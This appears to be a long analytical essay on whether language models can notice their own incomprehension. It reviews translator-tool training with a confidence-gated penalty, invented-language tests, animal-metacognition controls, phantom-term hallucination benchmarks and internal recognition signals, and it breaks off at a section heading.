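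The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, learns that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing the original. To find out how often answers change anyway, Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the original response had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had success on both question sets that a simpler strategy, such as choosing at random, could not explain. Anticipating an answer is a different skill from noticing that a text is unreadable, and models that did well in one game did not always do well in the other.

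Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions across six kinds of task. On five of them, the model chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The main measure is

withdrawal difference = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones, with the largest difference, 39.4 percentage points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five kept almost all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even on tasks where it got every answer right, much like the imaginary model that always declines. Cacioli interprets keeping everything as monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would behave the same way. The categories are somewhat fragile, since moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify about half the models.

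The sixth task resembles a paid call to a translator. The model could answer directly for full credit, take a hint first for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli describes as monitoring without regulating. But it scored 0.91 on this task, so answering directly was usually worth far more than the half credit available with a hint. Its choices may show only that most of the questions were easy for it.

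*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that it is still unclear whether models have genuine metacognition or imitate patterns from their training. Models may still succeed with an invented language despite the modest results in these games. Ackerman's models had to judge which of many difficult but readable questions they would get wrong. Noticing that no word of Kivari makes sense should require much less precise monitoring.

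## The Translate-R1 experiment, worked through

The experiment starts from a finding in *X-WebAgentBench* (2025), for which Wang, Tao and colleagues built a simulated online shop in 14 languages. Language models had to search the shop and click through its pages to buy what an instruction described, such as a large yellow coat for less than ¥40. In one trial the models could also translate pages into English, but they never did so in any of the languages. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models overestimated their command of other languages.

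Jayarao and colleagues add that the models missed large gains by ignoring the tool. The benchmark's scores support this only for the smaller models. When Wang and colleagues translated the whole shop with Google Translate, the average score of the small model Qwen2-7B rose from 15.1 to 18.8 out of 100, but GPT-4o's fell from 37.1 to 29.0. GPT-4o's scores in Arabic and Urdu dropped from over 34 to about 2, so the translation may have broken something in those two versions of the shop. Its average over the other 12 languages still fell, from 37.0 to 33.5. If a model does better without a translator, it is right not to use one, even if it is also overconfident.

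In Kivari and Toqal, by contrast, skipping the translator is nearly always a mistake, because Qwen3-4B solves almost none of the maths problems without it.

### Training with a translator

Jayarao and colleagues started from the released version of Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length and call tools. They trained it further on 273,000 exercises in 22 natural languages and the two invented ones. Six of the natural languages, including English and Arabic, are high-resource, 12 are low-resource, and four are in the lowest tier. The exercises cover maths, multiple-choice questions, writing to instructions, summarising and translating, but Kivari and Toqal appear only in the maths and translation exercises.

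Most of the exercises are translations from English, and a single mistranslated number would make the stored answer wrong. The researchers therefore translated each exercise back into English and had a language model compare the two English versions and reject any exercise whose answer might have changed. They also kept only maths problems that were at least 80% ordinary language and under 2,000 characters long. The exercises in the invented languages are based on the same English problems, so the maths filter should have removed most problems that a model could solve from the notation alone.

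The model could call the translator up to twice per exercise. For natural languages, the translator was a language model with 122 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as Qwen3-4B. For Kivari and Toqal, it was a program with the dictionary, called through the same interface.

A maths answer received a reward only if it matched the stored answer. For translation exercises, a language model gave up to two marks for accuracy and two for completeness, and the researchers divided the total by four. At each training step, Qwen3-4B attempted each of 768 exercises eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average for that exercise. Training lasted 100 steps in the run without a translator and 250 in each run with one.

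### The confidence gate

When there was no penalty for calling the translation tool, the model learned to translate almost everything. Tool use rose first in the invented and low-resource languages, and later in the high-resource ones, where it did not help with maths.

A penalty for each call should discourage this waste, but it can also discourage calls that the model needs. Suppose the model attempts a four-option question in Ewe eight times, and answers correctly five times with the translator and once by guessing without it. A rule that favours the correct attempt with the fewest calls gives its highest reward to the guess. If the model guessed blindly all eight times, it would be right at least once 90% of the time.

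Jayarao and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only when the model has shown that it can solve the problem without help. Their confidence gate adjusts the reward rᵢ of each correct attempt i as follows:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λw̃ᵢ, if S ≥ K and at least one correct attempt used the translator

r′ᵢ = rᵢ, otherwise

S is the number of correct attempts that did not use the translator, and K = 6 is the threshold. The weight w̃ᵢ is the attempt's translation cost minus the average cost of all the correct attempts, and λ = 0.1 sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if six attempts succeed without the translator, two succeed with one call each, and the cost is the number of calls, then the average cost is 0.25. The six attempts without the translator go up from 1 point to 1.025, and the other two drop to 0.925.

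The binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching a threshold in eight attempts without the translator. In the table, 6% is about the native success rate in invented-language maths, 25% is the rate expected from blind guessing among four options, and 65% is close to the rate in high-resource maths.

| Native success rate | At least 1 of 8 correct | At least 4 of 8 | At least 6 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
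| 6% | 39% | 0.07% | 0.0001% |
| 25% | 90% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 65% | over 99.9% | 89% | 43% |

With a threshold of six, the gate would fire with probability 0.43 at 65% native success and about one in a million at 6%. It needs no language label, because whether it fires depends on the model's own success rate. The researchers also tried a threshold of four, which gave 38% tool use on low-resource maths, compared with 58% for a threshold of six at the same stage of training.

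These probabilities are only a guide, since problems in the same language differ in difficulty. If the model solves one problem 95% of the time, that problem reaches the threshold 99% of the time, however badly the model does on the rest. The formula's second condition also matters, because all the attempts belong to one group of eight and the gate can't fire if more than two of them used the translator. The gate can keep a model that rarely translates from translating more, but it would do little to change one that already translates everything.

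With the gate, the model scored 74.5% on multiple-choice questions in low-resource languages, almost as much as the 76.0% it reached when calls carried no penalty. With a fixed penalty for every call, it scored 48.7%, about the same as before training, and its tool usage stayed at 1.4%.

That failure is odd, because using the translator raised the expected score by about 0.27 points per question, while the penalty was only 0.1. Varying the ungated penalties between 0.05 and 0.3 didn't change the outcome. Perhaps the model made too few calls early in training to learn how much they helped. Whatever the cause, a trained model may skip the translator because of how its training went, rather than because it estimates that it understands the text.

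### A related experiment with real languages

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, trained the same model to make the same decision with a different method. For each maths problem, they compared four attempts at the original with four attempts that included an English translation. If translation raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, they labelled it useful for that problem. In training, a correct answer without the translator then earned 1 point. A correct answer with the translator earned 1.1 points if translation was labelled useful for that problem and 0.9 if it wasn't. A wrong answer earned nothing.

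Kang and Kim's method measures how much translation helps, while the gate of Jayarao and colleagues depends mainly on how well the model does without it. If a problem is too hard for the model even in English, neither method penalises the model for calling the translator and then answering wrongly, but only Kang and Kim's could label the call as useless.

Translate-R1 trained a model on problems in Arabic, Thai and Swahili and also tested it on languages absent from this training. On the easiest maths set, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 56.3% in Yoruba and from 8.0% to 87.2% in Zulu. Across all four test sets and ten languages, the trained model averaged 54.4% accuracy and translated 20.3% of the inputs. Translating every input gave an average of 55.4%.

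Kang and Kim found the same problems with training as Wang and colleagues. Rewarding only correct answers led to more and more translation, and a fixed penalty suppressed it. But their untrained model used the translator more often than Wang and colleagues' had. When told that it could use a translator on inputs that were hard to interpret, Qwen3-4B did so on 9.9% of them.

The Translate-R1 experiment also compared problems within each language. In Yoruba, the trained model called the translator on 61.3% of the problems that the original model could consistently solve only with a translation, and on 22.8% of those it could consistently solve directly. In Zulu, the figures were 94.3% and 59.0%. Recognising the language would not by itself explain these differences. An invented language can't provide this comparison, because every text in it is equally unreadable.

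Kang and Kim report that models often expressed uncertainty about a question's meaning in their reasoning and then gave a confident final answer. This is consistent with a model noticing a problem and answering anyway. After Kang and Kim's training, however, such remarks are much weaker evidence that the model noticed a problem. Every translator call in the training examples follows a scripted passage in which the model writes that parts of the question are hard to understand, so the trained model could be repeating that passage out of habit.

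### Results in Kivari and Toqal

Jayarao and colleagues tested each version of their model on 100 maths problems and 100 translation exercises in the invented languages, half in Kivari and half in Toqal.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Maths, % correct | Tool usage in maths, % | Translation score, % | Tool usage in translation, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no translator | 6 | – | 3 | – |
| Trained without translator | 7 | – | 7 | – |
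| Untrained, translator available | 28.0 | 43.0 | 44.5 | 66.0 |
| Trained, free calls | 56.0 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 91.5 |
| Trained, fixed penalty per call | 49.0 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 71.0 |
| Trained, penalty without the gate | 48.0 | 46.5 | 37.0 | 56.5 |
| Trained, penalty with the gate | 54.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 75.5 |

Training without a translator hardly helped, as one would expect, because the reward depends only on whether the model's answer is right and carries no information about what the words mean. Over the same 100 steps, the model improved at many tasks in natural languages, so the training itself was working.

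Simply offering the translator to the untrained model raised its maths score from 6% to 28%. Training with the gate raised it to 54%, a gain of 26 points. With 100 problems, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.067

so the 95% confidence interval is 26 points plus or minus 13. The calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If both versions attempted the same problems, a paired analysis might narrow the interval. It also leaves out the chance that a second training run would turn out differently.

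The headline figure for the invented languages is a gain of 18.7 points. It is the average of the maths gain and the 11.3-point gain in translation:

(26.0 + 11.3) / 2 = 18.65

This average mixes the share of correct answers with a mark for quality. The translation half is also less certain. Its difference of 11.3 points on 100 exercises could have a margin of up to 14 points either way, depending on how much the marks vary, so the difference may be due to chance. The margin for the average is at most about 10 points.

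The translation scores are strange in another way. The program returns a perfect translation, so a model translating from Kivari into English could copy the output and should have earned nearly full marks. The larger Qwen3-8B, trained with free calls, had 100% tool usage in these exercises but scored only 68.0%. It may have reworded the translation or put it in the wrong format, or the language model that marked it may have been too strict. The maths scores are easier to interpret because they depend only on whether the final answer matches.

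Qwen3-8B gained more than the smaller model, mostly because it had used the translator less to begin with. Its maths score rose from 16.0% before training to 56.0% with the gate.

The table's results for invented languages alone give little reason to prefer the gate to a fixed penalty. The gate's maths score is 5 points higher, but the margin of error is about 14 points. Jayarao and colleagues also rate each version by R − αC, where R is the score, C is tool usage and α sets how heavily usage counts against the score. On invented-language maths, the fixed penalty scores 5 points lower but uses the tool 17.5 points less, so it rates higher once α exceeds 0.29. The evidence for the gate comes from natural languages, especially the multiple-choice questions, which had six times as many test items and a gap of 26 points.

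### Calls or problems

A tool usage of 63.5% could mean that the model called the translator on 63.5% of the problems, or that it made 63.5% of the calls it was allowed, at two per problem. Jayarao and colleagues caption the column "max 2 calls", which suggests a share of allowed calls, but they treat the same measure as a share of inputs when they discuss the natural languages. A model that made exactly one call on every problem would have a usage of 100% as a share of problems, but 50% as a share of allowed calls.

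The arithmetic suggests that usage is a share of possible calls rather than of problems. With one answer to each of 100 problems, a share of problems would have to be a whole percentage, whereas 127 of 200 possible calls gives the reported 63.5%. On the 300 high-resource maths problems, the gated model's usage was 26.8%, which matches 161 of 600 possible calls, while 80 problems would be 26.7% and 81 would be 27.0%. In high-resource translation exercises, three versions of the model have a usage of exactly 50.0%, which is what one call per exercise would give.

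The success rates provide a further check. With free calls, the model translated at least 95 of the 100 invented-language problems and solved 56, so its success rate on translated problems was about 57%. Its success rate on untranslated problems was about 7%. If the gated model had translated only 63.5% of the problems, it should have solved about 39 of them. It solved 54, roughly the number expected if it had translated more than 90. The model trained with a fixed penalty is an even clearer case. It solved 49 problems, up from 28 before training, although its usage rose only from 43.0% to 46.0%.

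For the untrained model, the same estimate gives about 43 translated problems. Its usage corresponds to 86 calls, so it probably called the tool twice on each. The tool instructions may explain why, because their example is to translate the input into English and then translate the answer back. If so, training partly taught the model to make single calls on more problems. All of these estimates assume that the model does equally well in every version once it has the English text.

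### How well the calls separate the languages

Before training, the model called the translator far more in the invented languages than in natural ones. In maths, its usage rate was 0.7% for high-resource languages, 7.3% for low-resource ones, 6.2% for the lowest tier and 43.0% for Kivari and Toqal. Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern at lower rates, with 0.3%, 1.6%, 0.8% and 17.5%.

To calculate d-prime, one can treat calls in the invented languages as hits and calls in the high-resource languages as false alarms. The last column below shows how far the score could move if the usage figures count calls rather than problems. For example, 127 calls could cover anywhere from 64 to 100 problems.

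| Version of Qwen3-4B | Usage, invented | Usage, high-resource | d-prime | Criterion c | Possible d-prime if usage counts calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.0% | 0.7% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 to 3.5 |
| Trained with the gate | 63.5% | 26.8% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 3.2 |
| Trained with free calls | 95.0% | 87.7% | 0.5 | −1.4 | −1.3 to 1.4 |

Only the model trained with no penalty for calls is clearly worse than the untrained model at separating the two kinds of text. Without that penalty, training gave it no incentive to separate the languages. The untrained model scores best, but the range for the gated model is so wide that it may be as good.

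The untrained model's score is also uncertain, because its false-alarm rate is close to zero. A rate of 0.7% on 300 problems is about two problems. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 2.4%, which alone would put d-prime between about 2.9 and 1.8. Qwen3-8B's score is uncertain for the same reason, since its rate of 0.3% is about one problem. Ignoring that uncertainty, its d-prime is 1.8 untrained, 1.4 with the gate and 1.2 with free calls.

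The untrained model had a high d-prime but gained little from it. It almost never translated text that it could read, but it probably left more than half of the unreadable problems untranslated and failed nearly all of those. Its signal-detection criterion was far too strict, given that using the tool carried no penalty. Training with the gate moved the criterion from 1.3 to about 0.1, and the maths score nearly doubled. The experiment shows a large change in response policy but no clear improvement in monitoring.

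### Does the model respond to comprehension?

Jayarao and colleagues conclude that on the invented languages the policy learned to "always translate". The 63.5% usage figure contradicts this if it is a share of problems. But it probably counts calls, in which case the gated model may have translated more than nine problems in ten, and "always" is only a slight exaggeration.

The paper's claim that the model translates only when it can't solve a task natively is harder to defend. On high-resource maths, the gated model made about 161 calls on 300 problems and got 65.3% right, while the untrained model made about four calls and got 64.3% right. So the gated model sent at least 81 problems, and perhaps twice as many, to the translator for no visible benefit.

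The boldest claim is that the results in Kivari and Toqal show the model assessing genuine comprehension "rather than surface cues". But the model had many chances to learn surface cues, because about 2% of the training exercises were in these two invented languages. If training drew on all the exercises evenly, 250 steps would have included about 4,200 exercises in Kivari or Toqal, with eight attempts at each. Over those roughly 34,000 attempts, the model could have learned that text made of these syllables earns more reward after translation, without assessing whether it understands the text. Jayarao and colleagues did not test the trained model on a new invented language, which might have distinguished the two explanations.

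In the translation exercises, the model had an even simpler cue, the name of the source language in the prompt. After a few hundred exercises, it can tell from the name "Kivari" or "Toqal" alone that a call will help, however plausible the name sounds. The maths prompt doesn't name the language, so this cue affects only the translation half of the 18.7-point gain.

The dictionary program always translated Kivari exactly, while even the large translator could make mistakes in Ewe or Twi. If the trained model calls the translator more often in Kivari, it may be because it has learned that those translations are more reliable. Rerunning the test with deliberate errors in the dictionary program's output would show how much this difference in reliability matters.

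Some evidence, however, suggests that the trained model responds to more than the look of the text. In low-resource languages, the gated model's translator usage was 55.6% in maths and 0.7% when the task was to write a text containing given keywords. The writing task requires little comprehension, and an English translation doesn't supply the wording that the answer needs. But each type of task has its own prompt, so the model could have learned from the prompts to use the translator for maths but not for writing. The invented languages had no writing tasks, so the same comparison can't be made for them.

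Jayarao and colleagues also show that the gated model tends to use the translator on nearly all of its eight attempts at a problem or on almost none. They take this as a sign that it decides problem by problem whether to translate. But their graph combines all the tiers, so a model that always translated Hausa and never translated French would produce the same two peaks.

The experiment shows that rewarding correct answers is enough to teach a small model to use a translator on text it can't read. Nobody had to label the languages or show the model when to call the translator. The maths gain is well outside the margin of error in Qwen3-4B and larger in Qwen3-8B, and training without a translator produced no comparable gain.

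The results from before training are just as useful. The model had not yet seen Kivari or Toqal, so the doubts about learned cues don't apply. Qwen3-4B could call a perfect translator without penalty, but it solved only 28% of the maths problems, half as many as it solved after training with unpenalised calls. The untrained model also called the translator about six times as often in Kivari and Toqal as in low-resource languages such as Hausa. No reward had taught it to treat invented words differently, so something about the text itself must have prompted the extra calls.

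## Telling noticed incomprehension from noticed strangeness

Qwen3-4B may have made the extra calls because it detected that it couldn't understand Kivari and Toqal, or because they look strange, with words like "tombirak" and "kerwom" that almost never occur in the text models learn from. Premise 5 of the argument for the method, that a model which declines has noticed that it does not understand, holds only under the first explanation.

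A very simple program could decline correctly without checking comprehension. It would compare the frequencies of letter sequences in a text with those in ordinary web pages and reject anything too unusual, much like the filter suggested on Language Log for Google Translate. Its d-prime would be very high, because it would reject nearly all text in an invented language and accept nearly all English. Suppose researchers then trained the model until it read Kivari fluently. If the model monitored its own comprehension, it would stop declining, whereas the program would still reject Kivari because the spelling would be just as unusual.

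Text in an invented language is always both unreadable and unusual, so a larger test cannot show whether a model refuses because it noticed that it could not understand the text or only that the text was strange.

### The dolphin and the third paddle

Psychologists who study animals have faced the same problem since 1995, when J. David Smith and colleagues published the first report of metacognition in a nonhuman species. They trained a dolphin to press one paddle when it heard a 2,100 Hz tone and another when it heard a lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 Hz. They then added a third paddle that replaced the current tone with an easy one. The dolphin seldom pressed it after low tones but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, as if it knew when it was unsure.

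In 2009, Hampton pointed out in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* that the dolphin could have done this without any access to its own uncertainty. Tones just below 2,100 Hz were the hardest, so they had brought the fewest rewards, and the dolphin may have learned to press the third paddle for those tones. The test with an invented language has the same flaw, because the model could be responding to the spelling rather than to its own incomprehension.

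Hampton distinguishes private mechanisms, which depend on something only the animal can access, from public ones, which depend on information anyone could observe. If a friend asks a psychologist whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she will say yes without searching her memory, and the friend could have judged this about as well as she did. Declining a text in Kivari may be similar, because an observer who sees the text can predict that the model won't understand it.

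Hampton discusses two public explanations besides learned cues like pitch. The table lists the controls that animal researchers have used against each, with a possible counterpart for language models.

| Alternative explanation | Control in animal experiments | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The animal has learned which stimuli seldom bring a reward. | Change the stimuli or the task, or delay feedback until after a batch of trials. | After any training, test with a new invented language that has a different syllable pattern. |
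| The animal reacts to its own hesitation. | Offer the choice before the test appears. | Make the model choose before it writes any reasoning. |
| The animal declines because no other response attracts it strongly. | Offer the choice before or after the test, but not during it. | Show the text and offer a translation before showing the question. |

One control is rarely enough to rule out other explanations. In one experiment, monkeys bet video tokens on each answer after giving it, which rules out competition between answering and declining. They also bet sensibly when the task changed from perception to memory, so they had not merely learned which pictures were hard. But their wrong answers tended to be slow, and they made small bets after slow answers, so they could have been basing their bets on how quickly they had answered.

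Hampton's own experiment of 2001 dealt with more of these objections. Monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test to win a favourite food or decline it for a less desirable but guaranteed reward. They made this choice before the test images appeared. On other trials they had to take the test, and they were less accurate on these than on the tests they chose to take. When the researchers showed no picture to remember, the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. Crystal (2019) writes that this approach came to be considered the gold standard for documenting metacognition in animals.

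The trials with no picture are the closest equivalent to an invented language, because the researchers know that the animal has nothing to remember. Alone, they have the same weakness, since the animal may be reacting to the unusual absence of a picture rather than to its lack of a memory. The comparison between accepted and forced tests is stronger because nothing visible distinguished the two. An invented language can't provide this comparison, because all of it is equally unreadable. One of Hampton's criteria for metacognition is that performance must vary. Adding English problems makes it vary, but the variation then coincides with a difference in spelling.

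The dispute continued for years. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, argued that simple mechanisms could explain the data from existing methods. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, replied that learned associations explained some of the important results poorly. The evidence since then has favored Smith's view. According to Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, researchers now agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes, but it remains unclear whether capuchin monkeys can.

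In one experiment that Subias and colleagues describe, researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, and it still declined tests appropriately. Cues in the test could not explain this, because the pulses affected the monkey's memory, not the screen. In another, macaques matched images of high or low contrast, and the contrast affected their confidence but not their accuracy. So even animals that can monitor their memory are partly swayed by appearances, and the same may be true of models. Researchers should measure how much monitoring and appearance each contribute, instead of asking which one is responsible.

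### Varying appearance and comprehension separately

To do this, they need texts that look ordinary but make no sense to the model, and texts that look strange but that it understands. Together with English and the invented language, these make a two-by-two design:

| | The model understands it | The model does not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | Mara has 84 apples and sells a quarter of them. How many apples remain? | Mara has 84 apples and sells a picker's quarter of them. How many apples remain? |
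| Looks strange | mAr/a h/As 84 aPp/Les a/Nd sEl/Ls a qUa/rTer oF tH/em. hO/w mA/ny aPp/Les rEm/aIn? | Velkot dus 84 kerwom hib zanpel ru tolmek nis gav. Fen dival kerwom monsek? |

The "picker's quarter" is a made-up measure named with common words. A model that treats it as an ordinary quarter will subtract 21 and answer 63, which is correct only for the version that uses one. The capitals and slashes make the third text look odd but leave the words readable. Researchers would have to confirm that the model solves such problems as often as the plain ones.

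Suppose three models each receive 100 problems of each kind and may decline any of them. The table gives the percentage of each kind that each model declines.

| Imaginary model | Ordinary, understood | Ordinary, not understood | Strange, understood | Strange, not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Comprehension monitor | 5 | 90 | 5 | 90 |
| Checks odd text only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90 |

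A test that used only English and an invented language would produce only the first and last columns, and all three models would have the same d-prime of 2.86 after the usual correction for extreme rates. The middle columns show that the first model responds only to appearance and the second only to comprehension.

Two averages summarise the differences. Let D be the percentage declined, with o for ordinary, s for strange, u for understood and n for not understood:

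comprehension effect = ½ [(D_on − D_ou) + (D_sn − D_su)]

appearance effect = ½ [(D_su − D_ou) + (D_sn − D_on)]

The novelty detector has a comprehension effect of 0 and an appearance effect of 85 points, and the comprehension monitor has the reverse. A real model might decline 5%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the problems in the four columns, from left to right, which gives a comprehension effect of 27.5 points and an appearance effect of 57.5. With 100 separate problems in each cell, the margin of error on each effect would be about 7.5 points.

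The third model separates readable from unreadable text very well, but only when something odd is present. Its score of 42.5 points on both measures could be mistaken for a mixture of the other two models' behavior, so researchers need to look at the four cells as well as the averages.

### Ordinary-looking terms that mean nothing

The best evidence on ordinary-looking text comes from questions about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, generated about 62,000 plausible terms and names. For technical terms, they blended parts of existing words and swapped words between terms. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". For names, they combined common patterns such as "Battle for" with rarer words such as "Wagner". They searched more than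 2.3 trillion tokens of text, mostly from the public web, books and papers, and discarded every candidate that appeared there.

They then asked models either whether the thing existed or about its meaning, date, place or another property. The second kind of question presupposes that the thing exists. A judging model classified the responses, and any that did not abstain counted as hallucinations. The six models that answered the full set hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about existence and 33.4% of questions about meaning. The next table gives results for several models on a smaller set of about 1,000 technical terms.

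| Model | Failed to abstain when asked whether the term exists | Failed to abstain when asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 35% of the terms when the question assumed they existed and 3% when it did not. The terms were the same in both cases, so their appearance cannot explain the difference. The model could apparently detect that many of them were unknown to it, but it often answered anyway when the question treated them as real. This matches the earlier distinction between monitoring and response policy. A researcher who asked only what the terms meant would underestimate the model's ability to detect unknown ones.

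The result for Qwen3-4B is more surprising. It abstained on more than 90% of questions about the meaning of ordinary-looking terms that don't exist. Yet a Qwen3 model of the same size, before training, had a tool usage of only 43.0% on maths in Kivari and Toqal. A pure novelty detector should have responded more to Kivari and Toqal, which look stranger. However, the tasks also differ in that the maths prompt required a final answer, while a model can easily answer a question about meaning with "I don't know that term".

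Jung and Gonen also compared the invented terms and names with common real ones and found that many models abstained more on the invented ones. But the models that abstained most on invented ones, including Qwen3-8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their success came from general caution.

Some of the invented terms may look slightly odd. "Vibrator third palatalization" and "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" would puzzle most readers. Two human raters found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones. They rated the invented names as equally plausible but significantly less specific. With only two raters, small differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

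The more basic limitation is that a model can understand the question "What does 'pericline circuit' mean?" without knowing the term, which is different from failing to understand a text. The picker's quarter comes closer to that failure, because without the term's meaning the model cannot work out what the problem asks it to calculate. Jung and Gonen did not test problems of this kind. The newest models in their study were from the Gemini 2.5 generation, so later models may behave differently.

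A model can abstain and still say something false. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 also made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. Scoring every abstention as a success would hide these errors. It would also hide the error of a model that correctly says it can't read Kivari but then identifies the language as Hungarian.

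An earlier test avoided unusual words altogether. In *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to invent terms made of several common words, then removed any that a Google search could find. Each question combined an invented term with a similar real one, such as "Turbo-jump dribble" with the basketball term "alley-oop". A valid response had to reject the invented term or admit not knowing it, and also treat the real one correctly. GPT-3.5 gave valid responses to 5.72% of these questions, and Llama 2 70B to 5.64%.

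The control questions contained two real terms, and GPT-3.5 answered 70.17% of them validly, so the invented terms must account for most of its failures. The models tested are old, but the results show what can happen when nothing in the spelling reveals that a term is invented. The test also becomes less reliable with age. One of its examples is a language model called Wolf, which did not exist when Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel wrote the paper, but someone may have used the name since.

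### Strange text that a model can use

Models can also get meaning from text that looks like garbage to people. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for such text. They shuffled the words of an ordinary text, inserted exclamation marks, and then repeatedly replaced single tokens. At each step, they kept the version from which two small models were most likely to reconstruct the original. One original was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its unnatural version begins "lEach and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly." and later includes fragments of computer code.

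The researchers gave these strings to five other models along with questions in normal English. They used two sets of texts. One described made-up entities, so that models could not answer from memory, and the other contained 100 easy maths problems. For comparison, they tested the shuffled text that the search had started from.

| Average accuracy of the five other models | Original text | Shuffled text | Unnatural text |
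|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about made-up entities | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Easy maths problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The unnatural text worked much better than the shuffled text, so the search did more than leave a few keywords in place. GPT-4o, for example, solved 53% of the maths problems from the unnatural versions and 25% from the shuffled ones. A program that rejected all strange text would have rejected many problems the model could solve.

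This shows that models can understand some strange text, but Duan and colleagues did not test whether models decline such text or ask for help with it. The strings also keep many of the original words and numbers, and the questions remain readable. The starfish example, for instance, still contains 7, 5 and 14. Accuracy on maths was also fairly low, so many of the strings do not count as understood.

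That last problem could be useful. Researchers could first require answers to all the strings, several times each, and separate the strings the model usually solves from those it usually fails. They could then offer a plain English version on request and check whether the model requests it more often for the strings it usually fails. Both groups would look strange, so a difference would be hard to attribute to strangeness alone. This design would resemble Hampton's comparison of accepted and forced tests. The underlying problems in the two groups would still need to be equally difficult, because a model may read a problem correctly and still fail it.

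What looks strange to a person may also look less strange to a model. A common measure of how unusual a text is for a model is the average surprise of its tokens:

S = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to each token tᵢ given the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. Researchers can use S to check that two sets of text are equally unusual for the model. The match can never be perfect, because understanding the beginning of a text makes the rest easier to predict. If two texts have equally odd spelling, the one the model understands will tend to have a lower S.

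### Signals inside the model

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found internal features that respond to whether a model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Changing the strength of these features could make the model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it didn't. This showed that the features affect the decision to answer, which a classifier alone could not have shown. But recognising a name is different from understanding a sentence, and an invented language gives the model few or no names to recognise.

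Familiarity can also matter when spelling is roughly the same. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) collected statements about well-known fictional things, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They also generated statements about invented things with a similar mix of letter pairs, such as "The city of Eustapor is located in Oklanian." Judging by the probabilities the models assigned to these statements, the invented ones were less familiar to them.

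The researchers asked 21 open models whether true statements were correct, then asked again after showing them a list of 100 fictional or invented statements. When the list contained fictional cities, the median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before, compared with 53% for the matching invented cities. For word definitions, the figures were 34% and 67%. The models therefore reacted to something beyond letter pairs. But a statement about Eustapor gives no reason to doubt that Surat is in India, so this reaction is hardly good monitoring. Dies and colleagues also looked for the effect in the models' internal activity, using classifiers that separate true statements from others. The changes there were far smaller, below 8% in every subject area.

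Pseudowords also produce a recognisable pattern in models' internal activity. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured the distances between sentences in the internal activity of each of 16 models, and how well these distances agree between models. Agreement was highest for natural sentences. The average correlation fell to .38 for lists of real words without sentence structure, .34 for sentences with nonsense content words and .31 for lists of nonsense words.

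The last figure is the most interesting because lists of nonsense words have neither meaning nor grammar, so the models must have been responding to other features that they all pick up, perhaps length or spelling. Wu and Khosla's four conditions cannot distinguish noticed incomprehension from noticed strangeness, since none of them contains odd-looking text that the models understand. The study also measured agreement between models rather than any reaction to incomprehension.

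The two-by-two design suggests a better test. Researchers could train a classifier to separate understood from not-understood text using only ordinary-looking examples, then apply it to strange-looking ones. If it still separated understood from not-understood text, it would be relying on a signal that does not depend on odd spelling. This is the same idea as moving the dolphin to a new range of tones.

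### Whether familiarity counts as monitoring

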